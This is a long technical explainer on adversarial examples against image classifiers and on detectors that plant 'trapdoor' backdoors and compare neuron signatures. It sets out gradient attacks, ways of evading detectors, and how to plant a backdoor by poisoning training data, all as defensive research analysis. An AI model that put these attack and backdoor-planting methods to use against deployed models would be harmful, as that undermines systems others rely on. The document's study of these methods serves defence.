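# Detecting adversarial examples with planted trapdoors and neuron signatures

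## Adversarial examples, detectors and the idea of planted bait

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known examples are images, such as a photograph of a truck that a classifier labels as a bird after changes too small for a person to notice. Some defences aim to make the classifier give the right label anyway. Others, called detectors, aim to flag the altered input so that the system can reject it. Some detectors rely on planted artefacts, which are weaknesses, or markers in chosen neurons, that the model's owner puts into the model during training. The detector flags an input when the model's internal activations show that the input has interacted with the planted artefact.

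### How a classifier assigns a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. In CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the list has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and, in most designs, replaces negative results with zero. The results are the layer's activations, one per artificial neuron. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

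Detectors often use the activations of the later layers, which reflect what the picture shows more than individual pixels. Two photographs of trucks may have few pixel values in common and still produce similar activation vectors just before the softmax.

A loss function measures how badly a model's output fits a given label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that label, which is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows as the probability falls. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the image to change the image.

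### How attacks follow the gradient

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a truck with a picture of a bird. Under the L∞ measure, the budget limits the change to any single pixel value, and a common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when each is treated as a list of numbers, and L0 is the number of altered pixels. A defence that works under one measure may fail under another.

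*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small budget is enough. Take a neuron that computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the neuron grows with the number of pixels. For 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 and weights that average 0.1 in size, the sum rises by about 9.6. Random noise of the same strength changes the sum far less, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average.

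The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this reasoning to a whole network in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the image *x*, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ stands for the weights and *y* for the true label.

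Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α, usually from a random starting point, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

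The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. For a target label *t* it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where *Z* stands for the logits. The first term keeps the change small, the second falls as the target's logit overtakes the rest, a search over *c* balances the two, and κ sets how large a lead the target should have.

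The versions of FGSM and PGD described above push the image away from its true label. A targeted version changes the image to reduce the loss for a label the attacker chooses. Targeted attacks matter most for planted bait because each trapdoor is planted to protect a particular label.

The direct remedy is adversarial training, in which the owner trains the classifier on PGD examples with their correct labels. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model this way. It was right only 46% of the time under their strongest attacks, but even that was a large advance. Carlini and Wagner observed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that researchers turned to detection because adversarial examples were difficult to classify correctly.

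### What a detector adds

A detector gives each input an alarm score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The attacker must therefore make the classifier give the wrong label while keeping the score below the threshold. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to attempt both, which is to add the detector's score, multiplied by a constant, to the classifier's loss and follow the gradient of the sum.

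The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither is informative alone. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it rarely flags ordinary images, or useless if it flags many of them. They ask researchers to report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Many papers use 5%, which would mean 50,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million ordinary images daily.

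AUC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random adversarial example gets a higher alarm score than a random ordinary input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the attack has made adversarial examples tend to score lower than ordinary inputs. A detector with a respectable AUC can still be useless, because AUC also counts thresholds that no operator would choose. In one 2026 test on CIFAR-10, a detector with an AUC of 0.65 caught under 3% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate, so it flagged ordinary images more often than attacks.

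Attack papers often report the attacker's success rate. Bryniarski and colleagues fix the detector's false positive rate, at 5% for example, and count the attacks that both get the chosen label and avoid being flagged. A success rate of 94% can then mean that every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6% of them, or that 6% failed to fool the classifier and the detector caught none.

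### The record of passive detectors

The first detectors were passive. They looked for a property that adversarial examples have and natural images lack. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. They first used a static attack, which ignores the detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed. They then wrote a loss function for each detector that rewarded both misclassification and evasion, and all ten failed. The table gives four of the cases.

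| What the detector examined | Static attack | Attack built to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% detection rate on MNIST | 100% success on MNIST, with an average change 10% larger |
| Inner layers, through a second network | 81% detection rate at 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | Complete evasion, with an average change 34% larger |
| How typical the last hidden layer's activations are | Effective on MNIST, ineffective on CIFAR-10 | Evasion on MNIST, with an average change 86% larger |
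| Disagreement among randomised runs of the network | 75% detection rate on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, with an average change about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |

Even after the fivefold increase on CIFAR-10, the altered photographs looked identical to the originals. The detector that read inner layers had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack, but it seemed strong in large part because the test was weak.

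A detector can also seem effective because of a peculiarity in the dataset, or because the informed attack used to test it was weak. One scheme used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images along their main directions of variation, and it separated natural from adversarial digits well. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the MNIST images, where natural digits are almost always black and attacks leave faint marks. The scheme found no difference on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. Their first informed attack on the detector based on randomised runs failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The values of the attack's loss function varied too widely for gradient descent to work, and an attack with a better loss function succeeded.

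Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial examples from ordinary images. Later passive detectors did little to change that. By 2020 researchers had shown weaknesses in three of them: feature squeezing, which compares the model's output before and after smoothing the image; MagNet, which combines a detector with a network that tries to repair the image; and a method based on the local dimensionality of activations.

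The position in 2026 is only slightly better. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to small bounded perturbations as largely unsolved and say that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. In face verification, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026), detectors have worked only when the set of people is small and stays the same between training and testing. Some researchers have moved to an easier problem. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes growing attention to attackers who cannot see the model and must send it many similar queries, a pattern a defender can watch for.

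*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) gives the most direct recent measurement of how often attacks aimed at a detector get past it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four standard detectors on CIFAR-10, targeting each one's own alarm score and changing pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier, 98% to 100% also got past the detector. Their own detector is a second classifier that checks how much probability it gives to the first one's label, and they trained it on attacks aimed at both. Against a PGD attack designed with this detector in mind, it reached an AUC of 0.79 and detected about 39% of examples at a 5% false positive rate. At its deployed thresholds, 57% of the examples from that attack got past, as did 96% from an L2 attack of the Carlini-Wagner type. These are the inventors' own tests, so an outside attacker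 may well do better.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also recorded activation signatures for each class and used them to make the training attacks harder to tell from genuine members of the class. Leaving out the signatures raised the AUC to 0.83 but lowered the second classifier's accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. The AUC dropped close to zero when they left out the training on attacks, so any detection they achieved came from training against an informed attacker.

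### Bait in place of a natural difference

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy, such as a server that legitimate users have no reason to visit, so any contact with it is suspicious. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to neural networks in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. The repeated failure of earlier defences suggested to them that it may be impossible in practice to stop attackers from computing adversarial examples. They proposed deciding in advance which adversarial examples attackers would find.

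The technique comes from backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a learned rule that gives a chosen target label to any input carrying a chosen pattern, called the trigger. To plant one, an attacker who can tamper with the training data stamps the trigger on a random portion of the images, changes their labels to the target label, and mixes them with the clean data. The trained model behaves normally on images without the trigger but gives the target label to almost any image that carries it. Shan and colleagues describe the result as a universal shortcut from the whole input space to one label.

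A trapdoor is a backdoor that a model's owner plants as bait. An attacker who wants the model to output the protected label follows the gradient towards low loss for that label, and the trapdoor should provide a wide, easy path there. An attack that follows this path produces activations similar to the trapdoor's, which the owner has recorded.

In principle, this answers the objection that defeated the passive detectors. The owner no longer has to discover what sets adversarial examples apart, because training has created a difference whose form the owner knows. But the defence now assumes that attacks will follow the bait. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that attackers always follow the trapdoor, and they relied on experiments to support this assumption. In 2020, they reported detection rates above 94% at a 5% false positive rate against attackers who ignored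 the defence. A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and reduced the detector's AUC to below 0.5.

### What the attacker may know

Two such opposite results can both be correct, since they assume different attackers. In the basic setting of Shan and colleagues the attacker has the trapdoored model itself, with its architecture and all its weights. The attacker has neither the training data, clean or trapdoored, nor the detector, which the owner keeps secure and can reset together with the trapdoor if it leaks. Within that setting they distinguish three levels of knowledge:

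- A static adversary has no knowledge of the defence and attacks the model as if it were unprotected.
- A skilled adversary knows that the model contains one or more trapdoors and that the detector examines activations, but does not know the trapdoor's shape or position.
- An oracle adversary knows the trapdoor exactly, including its shape, location and intensity, and its full neuron signature.

Carlini and Wagner had used a similar scale in 2017. Their zero-knowledge attacker matches the static adversary, and their perfect-knowledge attacker, who knows the detector's parameters, comes close to the oracle. The two papers use "white box" differently. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacker can compute gradients through both the classifier and the detector, whereas the basic white-box setting of Shan and colleagues gives the attacker access to the classifier alone. A detection rate reported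 for a "white-box attack" may therefore have been measured against an attacker who did not know the detector existed.

Keeping a detector hidden had not helped much in the past. Carlini and Wagner also tested a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows how the owner trained the defence but has only a substitute model trained on different data. Against the scheme with the extra "adversarial" class, 98% of the attacks computed on the substitute also worked on the real model, and the average change to the input was only 4% larger than for an undefended model. A trapdoor is harder to copy, because repeating the owner's training procedure would produce a different random pattern. But the attacker in the basic setting doesn't need a substitute, because they already have the real model, whose weights contain the trapdoor.

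## Planting a trapdoor in an image classifier

The owner plants a trapdoor the way an attacker plants a backdoor, by adding stamped and relabelled copies of some images to the training data. Shan and colleagues first posted the design in April 2019 as *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* and revised it until September 2020. Some numbers changed between drafts.

### Stamping the pattern

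A trapdoor Δ has three components. The pattern δ is an array of the same size as the image, with one value for each pixel and colour channel. The mask *M* has the same shape and sets how strongly the pattern shows at each position. The mask ratio κ is the strength inside the stamped area. The owner computes each entry of the stamped image as a blend of the original and the pattern:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j,c})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j,c}\,\delta_{i,j,c}$$

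Here *i* and *j* give the pixel's position, *c* gives its colour channel, and *m* is the mask's value there. The pixel is unchanged where *m* is 0 and replaced by the pattern where *m* is 1. Shan and colleagues set *m* to 0 outside the stamped area and to κ = 0.1 inside it, so a stamped pixel is 90% original image and 10% pattern.

A pixel with brightness 200, at a position where the pattern's value is 0, gets a new brightness of 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180. A pixel with brightness 40 at the same position would become 36. The change is always *m*(δ − *x*), so the same trapdoor alters different images by different amounts. The paper abbreviates the stamped image as *x* + Δ, but Δ varies with the image.

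For a model with a single protected label, the stamped area is a 6 × 6 square in the bottom right corner. It covers 36 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or 3.5%. Its values are random noise from a normal distribution. The square is hard to see at a mask ratio of 0.1, so Shan and colleagues raised the ratio to 1 for the paper's illustrations.

### The trapdoor and the attacker's budget

A pixel changes most when a black pattern value falls on a white pixel, or the reverse. The change is then 0.1 × 255 = 25.5 brightness levels, about three times the usual attack budget of 8. Shan and colleagues used that budget for four of their six test attacks: FGSM, PGD, BPDA (a version of PGD that approximates the gradient of layers that have none), and SPSA (which estimates the slope of the loss from small random changes).

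An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels can copy the trapdoor exactly only where the pixel and the pattern differ by 80 levels or less, because 0.1 × 80 = 8. Where they differ by more, the attacker can make only part of the change. For the pixel that the owner darkened from 200 to 180, the attacker can reach only 192, which is 40% of the way.

The attacker can, however, change every pixel, while the trapdoor changes only a few. On a CIFAR-10 image, the square has 36 × 3 = 108 entries. If all of them changed by 25.5, the L2 distance between the stamped image and the original would be 25.5 × √108 ≈ 265. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 entries by 8 moves the image by 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443. The attacker can therefore make a larger total change, but must keep the change to each entry small. The attacker's image may combine a weakened copy of the square with many small changes elsewhere.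 The defence works only if such an approximation produces activations close to those of the real trapdoor.

This arithmetic also qualifies Shan and colleagues' claim that trapdoors are shortcuts that are easier to find, and smaller, than any natural weakness of the model. A trapdoor alters few pixels, but it is not small under the L∞ measure. Nearly all their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the trapdoored models without a detector, and about as often against models that had no trapdoor. For the four attacks with a budget of 8, this means natural weaknesses were available within 8 levels, closer than the full trapdoor.

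An owner would need a mask ratio of at most 8/255, or about 0.03, to fit the entire trapdoor inside a budget of 8. The pattern would then be fainter and presumably harder for the network to learn. The other two test attacks, Carlini-Wagner and its relative Elastic Net, have no fixed budget, so they could in principle reproduce the full trapdoor.

### The training objective

The training loss has one term for accuracy on ordinary images and one for the trapdoor, which should produce the protected label *y*<sub>t</sub>:

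$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(y_t, F_\theta(x+\Delta)\big), \qquad y \neq y_t$$

*F*<sub>θ</sub> is the classifier with weights θ, *y* is the true label of image *x*, and ℓ is the loss. λ sets how much the trapdoor counts relative to ordinary accuracy. The condition *y* ≠ *y*<sub>t</sub> excludes images already in the protected class from trapdoor training, since the network could label those correctly from their content and would learn little about the pattern. Shan and colleagues modelled this objective on 2017 work by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who used it to plant malicious backdoors.

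Suppose that partway through training, the network gives the correct label of an ordinary truck image a probability of 0.95. When the same image carries the trapdoor, the network gives "bird", the protected label, a probability of only 0.10. The cross-entropy losses are −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for the ordinary image and −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.30 for the one with the trapdoor. With λ = 1, almost all of the total loss comes from the trapdoor, so the next updates mostly train the network on the trapdoor pattern. Lowering λ to 0.1 reduces the trapdoor's contribution to 0.23, which is still the larger share, but its gradient is a tenth as large.

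The paper's table of training settings lists the injection ratio, which is the number of trapdoored images divided by the number of clean ones, but no value for λ. If every image in the enlarged training set counts equally and the injection ratio is *r*, the average loss is proportional to the clean loss plus *r* times the trapdoor loss, so *r* takes the place of λ.

Shan and colleagues varied the injection ratio and found that the network failed to learn the trapdoor only when the ratio was very small, below about 0.03 on GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Detection also failed in those cases. Above that level, the trapdoor worked well. They expected a high ratio to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

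The paper gives two different sets of ratios. The text of the appendix lists 0.1 for the digit, traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 models and 0.01 for the face model, while the table of settings for models with every label protected lists 0.5 for all four. The smaller values may belong to the models with one protected label, though Shan and colleagues do not say so. This is plausible because the face data contain 375,645 training images of 1,283 people. A ratio of 0.01 would supply about 3,756 trapdoored images, or about three for each person's trapdoor, compared with about 146 each at a ratio of 0.5. The mask ratio for faces is also inconsistent, at 0.1 in the text and 0.2 in the table. At 0.2, the largest change to a pixel would be 51 levels.

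The owner has reason to stamp a large and varied sample of images, because the paper's guarantee is weaker for images unlike those used in training. Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor effective if a stamped image gets the protected label with probability at least 1 − μ, for some small μ. The owner can establish this only for the kind of images used in training. If the attacker's images come from a somewhat different distribution, and ρ is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, the guarantee weakens to 1 − (μ + ρ). With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, for example, it falls from 97% to 92%. The guarantee covers only attacks whose activations already resemble the trapdoor's.

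### One trapdoor for every label

An owner who protects only the "20 km/h limit" label of a traffic-sign classifier has no bait for an attacker who wants a stop sign read as "no overtaking". To cover every label, the owner plants a separate trapdoor Δ<sub>t</sub> for each, and the second term of the loss becomes a sum:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_{y_t \neq y} \ell\big(y_t, F_\theta(x+\Delta_t)\big)$$

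Taken literally, the sum includes a stamped copy of each image for every label except its own. That is nine copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,282 per image on the face data, where 375,645 images would produce about 482 million copies. With an injection ratio of 0.5, the owner instead trains on a random sample of about 188,000 of these copies.

The trapdoors must differ inside the network as well as on the image, because the detector compares an input with the neuron signature recorded for the label the classifier has just given it. If two trapdoors produced nearly the same activations, the detector could not use their signatures to tell attacks on one label from attacks on the other. Shan and colleagues therefore replaced the corner square with five 3 × 3 squares at random positions. They drew the brightness values of each square independently and chose the mean and spread of the noise separately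 for each trapdoor. On the 224 × 224 face images, the squares are 21 × 21 pixels. The five squares cover about 4.4% of the image in both sizes.

The paper gives the mean and the spread as members of the set {0, 255}, which literally allows only those two values, but the intended meaning is probably the range from 0 to 255. The difference matters because a spread of 0 gives a square of uniform colour, and a spread of 255 gives many values outside the brightness scale, which the owner would have to clip.

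### Checking the trained model and counting the cost

After training, the owner measures the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, which should match that of a model trained without trapdoors. The owner also measures the trapdoor success rate, the share of stamped test images that get the protected label. Shan and colleagues tuned the trapdoors and the training until this rate was at least 97% for every label, even in the face model with its 1,283 trapdoors.

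A high success rate shows that the network has learned the full pattern at full strength, but not how well the pattern works when its changes are limited to 8 brightness levels, which is closer to what an attacker with that budget can produce. An owner could measure this by capping every change in the stamped images at 8 levels and counting how many images still get the protected label.

The four models ranged from a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers to a face classifier built on ResNet-50, a standard deep network with more than 25 million weights. Shan and colleagues trained all four in batches of 32 images with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. The table gives the models' results with every label protected.

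| Dataset | Labels | Training images | Passes through the data | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 50,000 | 5 | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 35,288 | 30 | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 50,000 | 60 | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375,645 | 30 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 1.04 percentage points, on traffic signs, where the model misread about 130 more of its 12,630 test images. The face model's error rate doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, or about 385 more mistakes on its 64,150 test images. An earlier draft of the paper, which used a smaller face network and images of 55 × 47 pixels, reported a loss of 1.4 points on faces. Shan and colleagues call the effect on ordinary classification negligible, and for many uses it would be, though it looks larger as a change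 in the number of errors. With only one trapdoor, the loss of accuracy was negligible in all four models.

Training took more passes through the data on two of the four datasets. The ordinary face and traffic-sign models converged after 20 passes, and the versions with every label protected needed 30. The digit and CIFAR-10 models needed no extra passes. From these counts, Shan and colleagues put the increase in training time at no more than 50%. Counting passes may understate the increase, because the trapdoored copies also enlarge the training set. If a pass covers the whole enlarged set and the injection ratio is 0.5, each pass takes 50% longer, and 30 passes require 2.25 times the original computation.

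Even the higher figure is small compared with the figure for adversarial training with PGD, which computes a new attack on the training images at every update. Stamping a fixed pattern takes one multiplication and one addition per pixel, and the owner can do it once in advance.

### Choosing the pattern, its size and the number of trapdoors

The method allows many other trapdoors, since the pattern can hold any values and the owner can vary its size, position and strength, as well as the number of trapdoors per label. Shan and colleagues tested simple squares of noise and left most other variations to future work. Their results show that one convenient design can be planted easily, but give little guidance on which design best lures attacks.

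Some of the trade-offs follow from the formulas. A stronger or larger pattern should be easier for the network to learn, but it also moves the stamped image too far from the original for an attacker with a small perturbation budget to reach. Such an attacker can reach a fainter pattern, but the network may need more trapdoored training images to learn it.

Protecting more labels closes the gaps between them and makes the trapdoors harder to spot with scanners that look for one or a few unusual labels. It also gives the network more to learn, but Shan and colleagues argue that the network has enough capacity, because networks can learn thousands of associations between kinds of image and labels, and many neurons in deployed networks contribute little to ordinary classification. The success rate of 97% or more in the face model supports this argument.

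Interference between trapdoors is the more likely limit. Shan and colleagues found that detection rates were slightly lower with all labels protected than with one. They suggested that as the number of trapdoors grows, some begin to interfere with each other and weaken the shortcuts they create, and they wrote that the drop was more visible in the face model. Their published figures do not bear out that last point. Averaged over the six attacks, at a 5% false positive rate and against a static attacker in 2020, the detection rate fell from 98.4% to 97.6% on faces. It fell further on CIFAR-10, from 98.9% to 97.5%, with only ten trapdoors. (Attackers who knew the defence did far better within a year, so these rates are useful here only for comparing one design with another.)

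The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of interference, because the shape of the trapdoor changed along with the number of trapdoors. Models with one protected label used a 6 × 6 square in the corner, while models with all labels protected used five scattered squares. The single-label average for faces covers a random sample of 100 of the 1,283 people. A better test would keep the pattern type fixed and add trapdoors in stages.

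An image probably has room for enough distinct patterns. A 3 × 3 square fits into a 32 × 32 image in 900 positions, so there are nearly five trillion ways to place five squares, even before their colours vary. But patterns with quite different pixels may still produce similar activations, which random placement does not directly prevent. Shan and colleagues considered random placement adequate for 10 or 43 labels. For larger models, they proposed repeatedly finding and replacing patterns that interfere, or developing a measure of interference that the owner could apply during training.

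An owner can also plant several trapdoors for the same label. Shan and colleagues tried up to 13 per label on MNIST, hoping to cover more of the space of activations and leave an attacker fewer ways to avoid the trapdoors. The extra trapdoors alone helped only slightly against attackers who knew how many there were.

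## Recording the neuron signature and setting the alarm

To detect adversarial examples with a trapdoored model, the owner has to record how its neurons respond to each trapdoor and decide how closely an input must match that record before the system flags it. Neither step changes the model's weights, so the owner can repeat both at any time.

### The signature as an average

Shan and colleagues define the neuron signature of a trapdoor Δ as the expected activation vector of inputs that carry it:

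$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,F_\theta(x)\neq y_t}\; g(x+\Delta)$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the vector of activations that the network produces for input *x* at a chosen layer, by default the one just before the softmax layer. In the digit and traffic-sign models that layer has 512 neurons, so each signature is a list of 512 numbers. To estimate a signature, the owner stamps the trapdoor on many sample images, runs them through the network and averages the activation vectors entry by entry. The owner leaves out images that the classifier already assigns to the protected label *y*<sub>t</sub>, because images of real birds, for example, would add their own features to the signature of the "bird" trapdoor.

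Suppose the chosen layer has only three neurons. A stamped picture of a truck produces the activations (2, 0, 5), and a stamped picture of a ship produces (4, 0, 3). Their average is *S* = (3, 0, 4). With many more images, the average keeps what the trapdoor contributes every time and evens out the differences between trucks and ships.

### Comparing an input with the signature

When an input arrives, the classifier first gives it a label. The detector takes the signature and the threshold φ<sub>t</sub> stored for that label and computes the cosine similarity between the input's activations and the signature:

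$$\cos\big(g(x),S\big)=\frac{g(x)\cdot S}{\|g(x)\|\,\|S\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It cannot fall below 0 in the digit and traffic-sign models, because the activations at this layer are never negative. The detector flags the input if the result exceeds φ<sub>t</sub>. The following example uses *S* = (3, 0, 4), whose length is 5, and a threshold of 0.8.

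| Input | Activations | Product with *S* | Length | Cosine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (4, 3, 0) | 12 | 5 | 12 / (5 × 5) = 0.48 | Accepted |
| Attacked | (3, 1, 4) | 25 | 5.10 | 25 / (5.10 × 5) = 0.98 | Flagged |

Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall strength of the activations. If the attack had produced (6, 2, 8), twice the activations in the table, the cosine would still be 0.98. A detector using straight-line distance would have missed this attack, because (6, 2, 8) is farther from the signature (5.4) than the ordinary input is (5.1). Shan and colleagues mention distance as an alternative and leave the search for the best measure to later work.

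The detector makes one comparison per input, however many labels the owner protects, so its running cost is tiny beside that of the classifier.

### Setting the threshold

The owner computes the same cosine for a set of ordinary images and sets φ<sub>t</sub> at a percentile of the results, such as the 95th for a 5% false positive rate. This takes no adversarial examples, so the owner doesn't have to guess which attack an adversary will use. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) sets its detector's threshold the same way, so that no more than 5% of legitimate samples exceed it.

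Shan and colleagues describe the calibration images only as known benign images, but the choice matters. The detector compares an input with the "bird" signature only when the classifier has labelled it "bird", and most such inputs will be real birds. Real birds and stamped images both lead the network to output "bird", so their activations just before the final layer are probably more alike than those of trucks and stamped images. A threshold based on a mixture of all classes could therefore be too low for birds and flag more than 5% of them. Calibrating each threshold on ordinary images that the classifier gives the corresponding label would be safer.

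Separate calibration for each label requires more images. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact version of the percentile rule that shows how many. For *n* ordinary scores in ascending order and a desired false positive rate α, the threshold is the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof is short. If the next ordinary image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the *n* + 1 − *k* places above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), which is at most α. If *k* is larger than *n*, no finite threshold gives the guarantee, and the rule sets the threshold at infinity, which switches the detector off.

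This becomes a problem for the face model of Shan and colleagues, whose 64,150 test images cover 1,283 people, an average of 50 images each. With 50 calibration images and α = 5%, *k* is 49 and the expected false positive rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. With α = 1%, *k* is 51, more than the number of images, so the owner cannot set a threshold. The owner would need at least 99 ordinary images of each person.

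The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have drawn, so a particular small set can give a rate well above the target. Yun and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with their own detector, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers and uses no planted artefact. They set a target of 5% and drew 100 random calibration sets. With 100 images per set, the rate on fresh images averaged 5.25%, but it was about 8.3% or higher in the worst 5% of draws. With 1,000 images per set, the 8.3% figure fell to 6.2%.

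### Which layer and how many neurons

The signature comes from the layer just before the softmax by default, but it can come from other layers. Shan and colleagues tested signatures from each layer of the traffic-sign model, which has six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, against Carlini-Wagner attacks. Every layer after the first two produced a signature that detected more than 96% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

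The first two layers may be weak because their neurons respond to small patches of the image. The trapdoor is a faint pattern on about 4% of the area, so most of their activations depend on the rest of the picture. An attack that only approximates the trapdoor with small changes spread over the image would also produce quite different activations in these layers. Later layers combine information from the whole image to produce the label, which the attack and the trapdoor share.

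The owner doesn't need to record a whole layer. Shan and colleagues sampled neurons at random from the layers after the first two and found that about 900 were enough to keep the detection rate above 96%. If the convolutions preserve the image's width and height, the third layer alone has 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 activations, so 900 is a small fraction of the total. They report similar results for other models, including the one for CIFAR-10. The published layer-by-layer figures cover only the Carlini-Wagner attack, which made no attempt to evade detection.

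Each choice of neurons needs its own threshold. If the detector in the three-neuron example used only the first two neurons, the signature would be (3, 0). The ordinary input would become (4, 3), with a cosine of 0.80, and the attacked one (3, 1), with a cosine of 0.95. A threshold between these scores would still separate the two inputs, but the old threshold of 0.8 equals the ordinary input's score. The choice of neurons became important later, when Shan and colleagues tried switching between random subsets to counter informed attackers.

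### Detection rates against attackers who ignored the detector

Shan and colleagues tested the detector in 2020 on the digit, traffic-sign, CIFAR-10 and face models. All six attacks targeted protected labels and came from static attackers, so the detection rates below apply only to attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

With one protected label, the lowest detection rate at a 5% false positive rate was 93.8%, for the SPSA attack on traffic signs. The detector caught every PGD and BPDA attack on all four models, and the AUC was above 0.98 throughout. With every label protected, the lowest rate was 94.0%, for Carlini-Wagner and Elastic Net on CIFAR-10. When Shan and colleagues lowered the false positive rate to 2%, the lowest rates fell to about 89% with one protected label and 88.3% with all of them.

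The attacks used fixed, fairly modest settings. PGD took 100 steps of 0.1 brightness levels, so a pixel needed 80 steps in the same direction to reach the limit of 8. Such small steps follow the nearest slope closely, and trapdoors rely on that behaviour. An attack with larger steps and many random starting points would have searched more widely for natural weaknesses, even without any knowledge of the detector.

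For comparison, Shan and colleagues ran three passive detectors on the same tasks: feature squeezing, MagNet and a method based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID estimates how many dimensions the activations around an input fill, a number that often differs between ordinary and adversarial inputs. The table gives each detector's average detection rate over the six attacks when trapdoors protected every label, with its lowest rate in brackets.

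| Dataset | Trapdoors | Feature squeezing | MagNet | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% (94%) | 97% (94%) | 94% (83%) | 92% (86%) |
| GTSRB | 97% (96%) | 80% (45%) | 95% (89%) | 90% (67%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% (94%) | 78% (33%) | 93% (82%) | 90% (79%) |
| YouTube Face | 98% (95%) | 80% (59%) | 95% (89%) | 85% (72%) |

Trapdoors had the highest average detection rate on every dataset, but they beat MagNet by only two to four points. The methods differed more in their lowest rates. Feature squeezing caught nearly all Carlini-Wagner attacks but only a third of the FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, while the trapdoor detector's rate was at least 94% for every attack.

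MagNet's false positive rate in this comparison ranged from 4.7% to 7.9% instead of being fixed at 5%, which helped it on three of the four datasets. The published average detection rate for feature squeezing on traffic signs is 90%, but the six individual rates average 80%, so this report uses 80%. The text also gives LID's lowest detection rate as 72%, but the results include a rate of 67% for BPDA on traffic signs.

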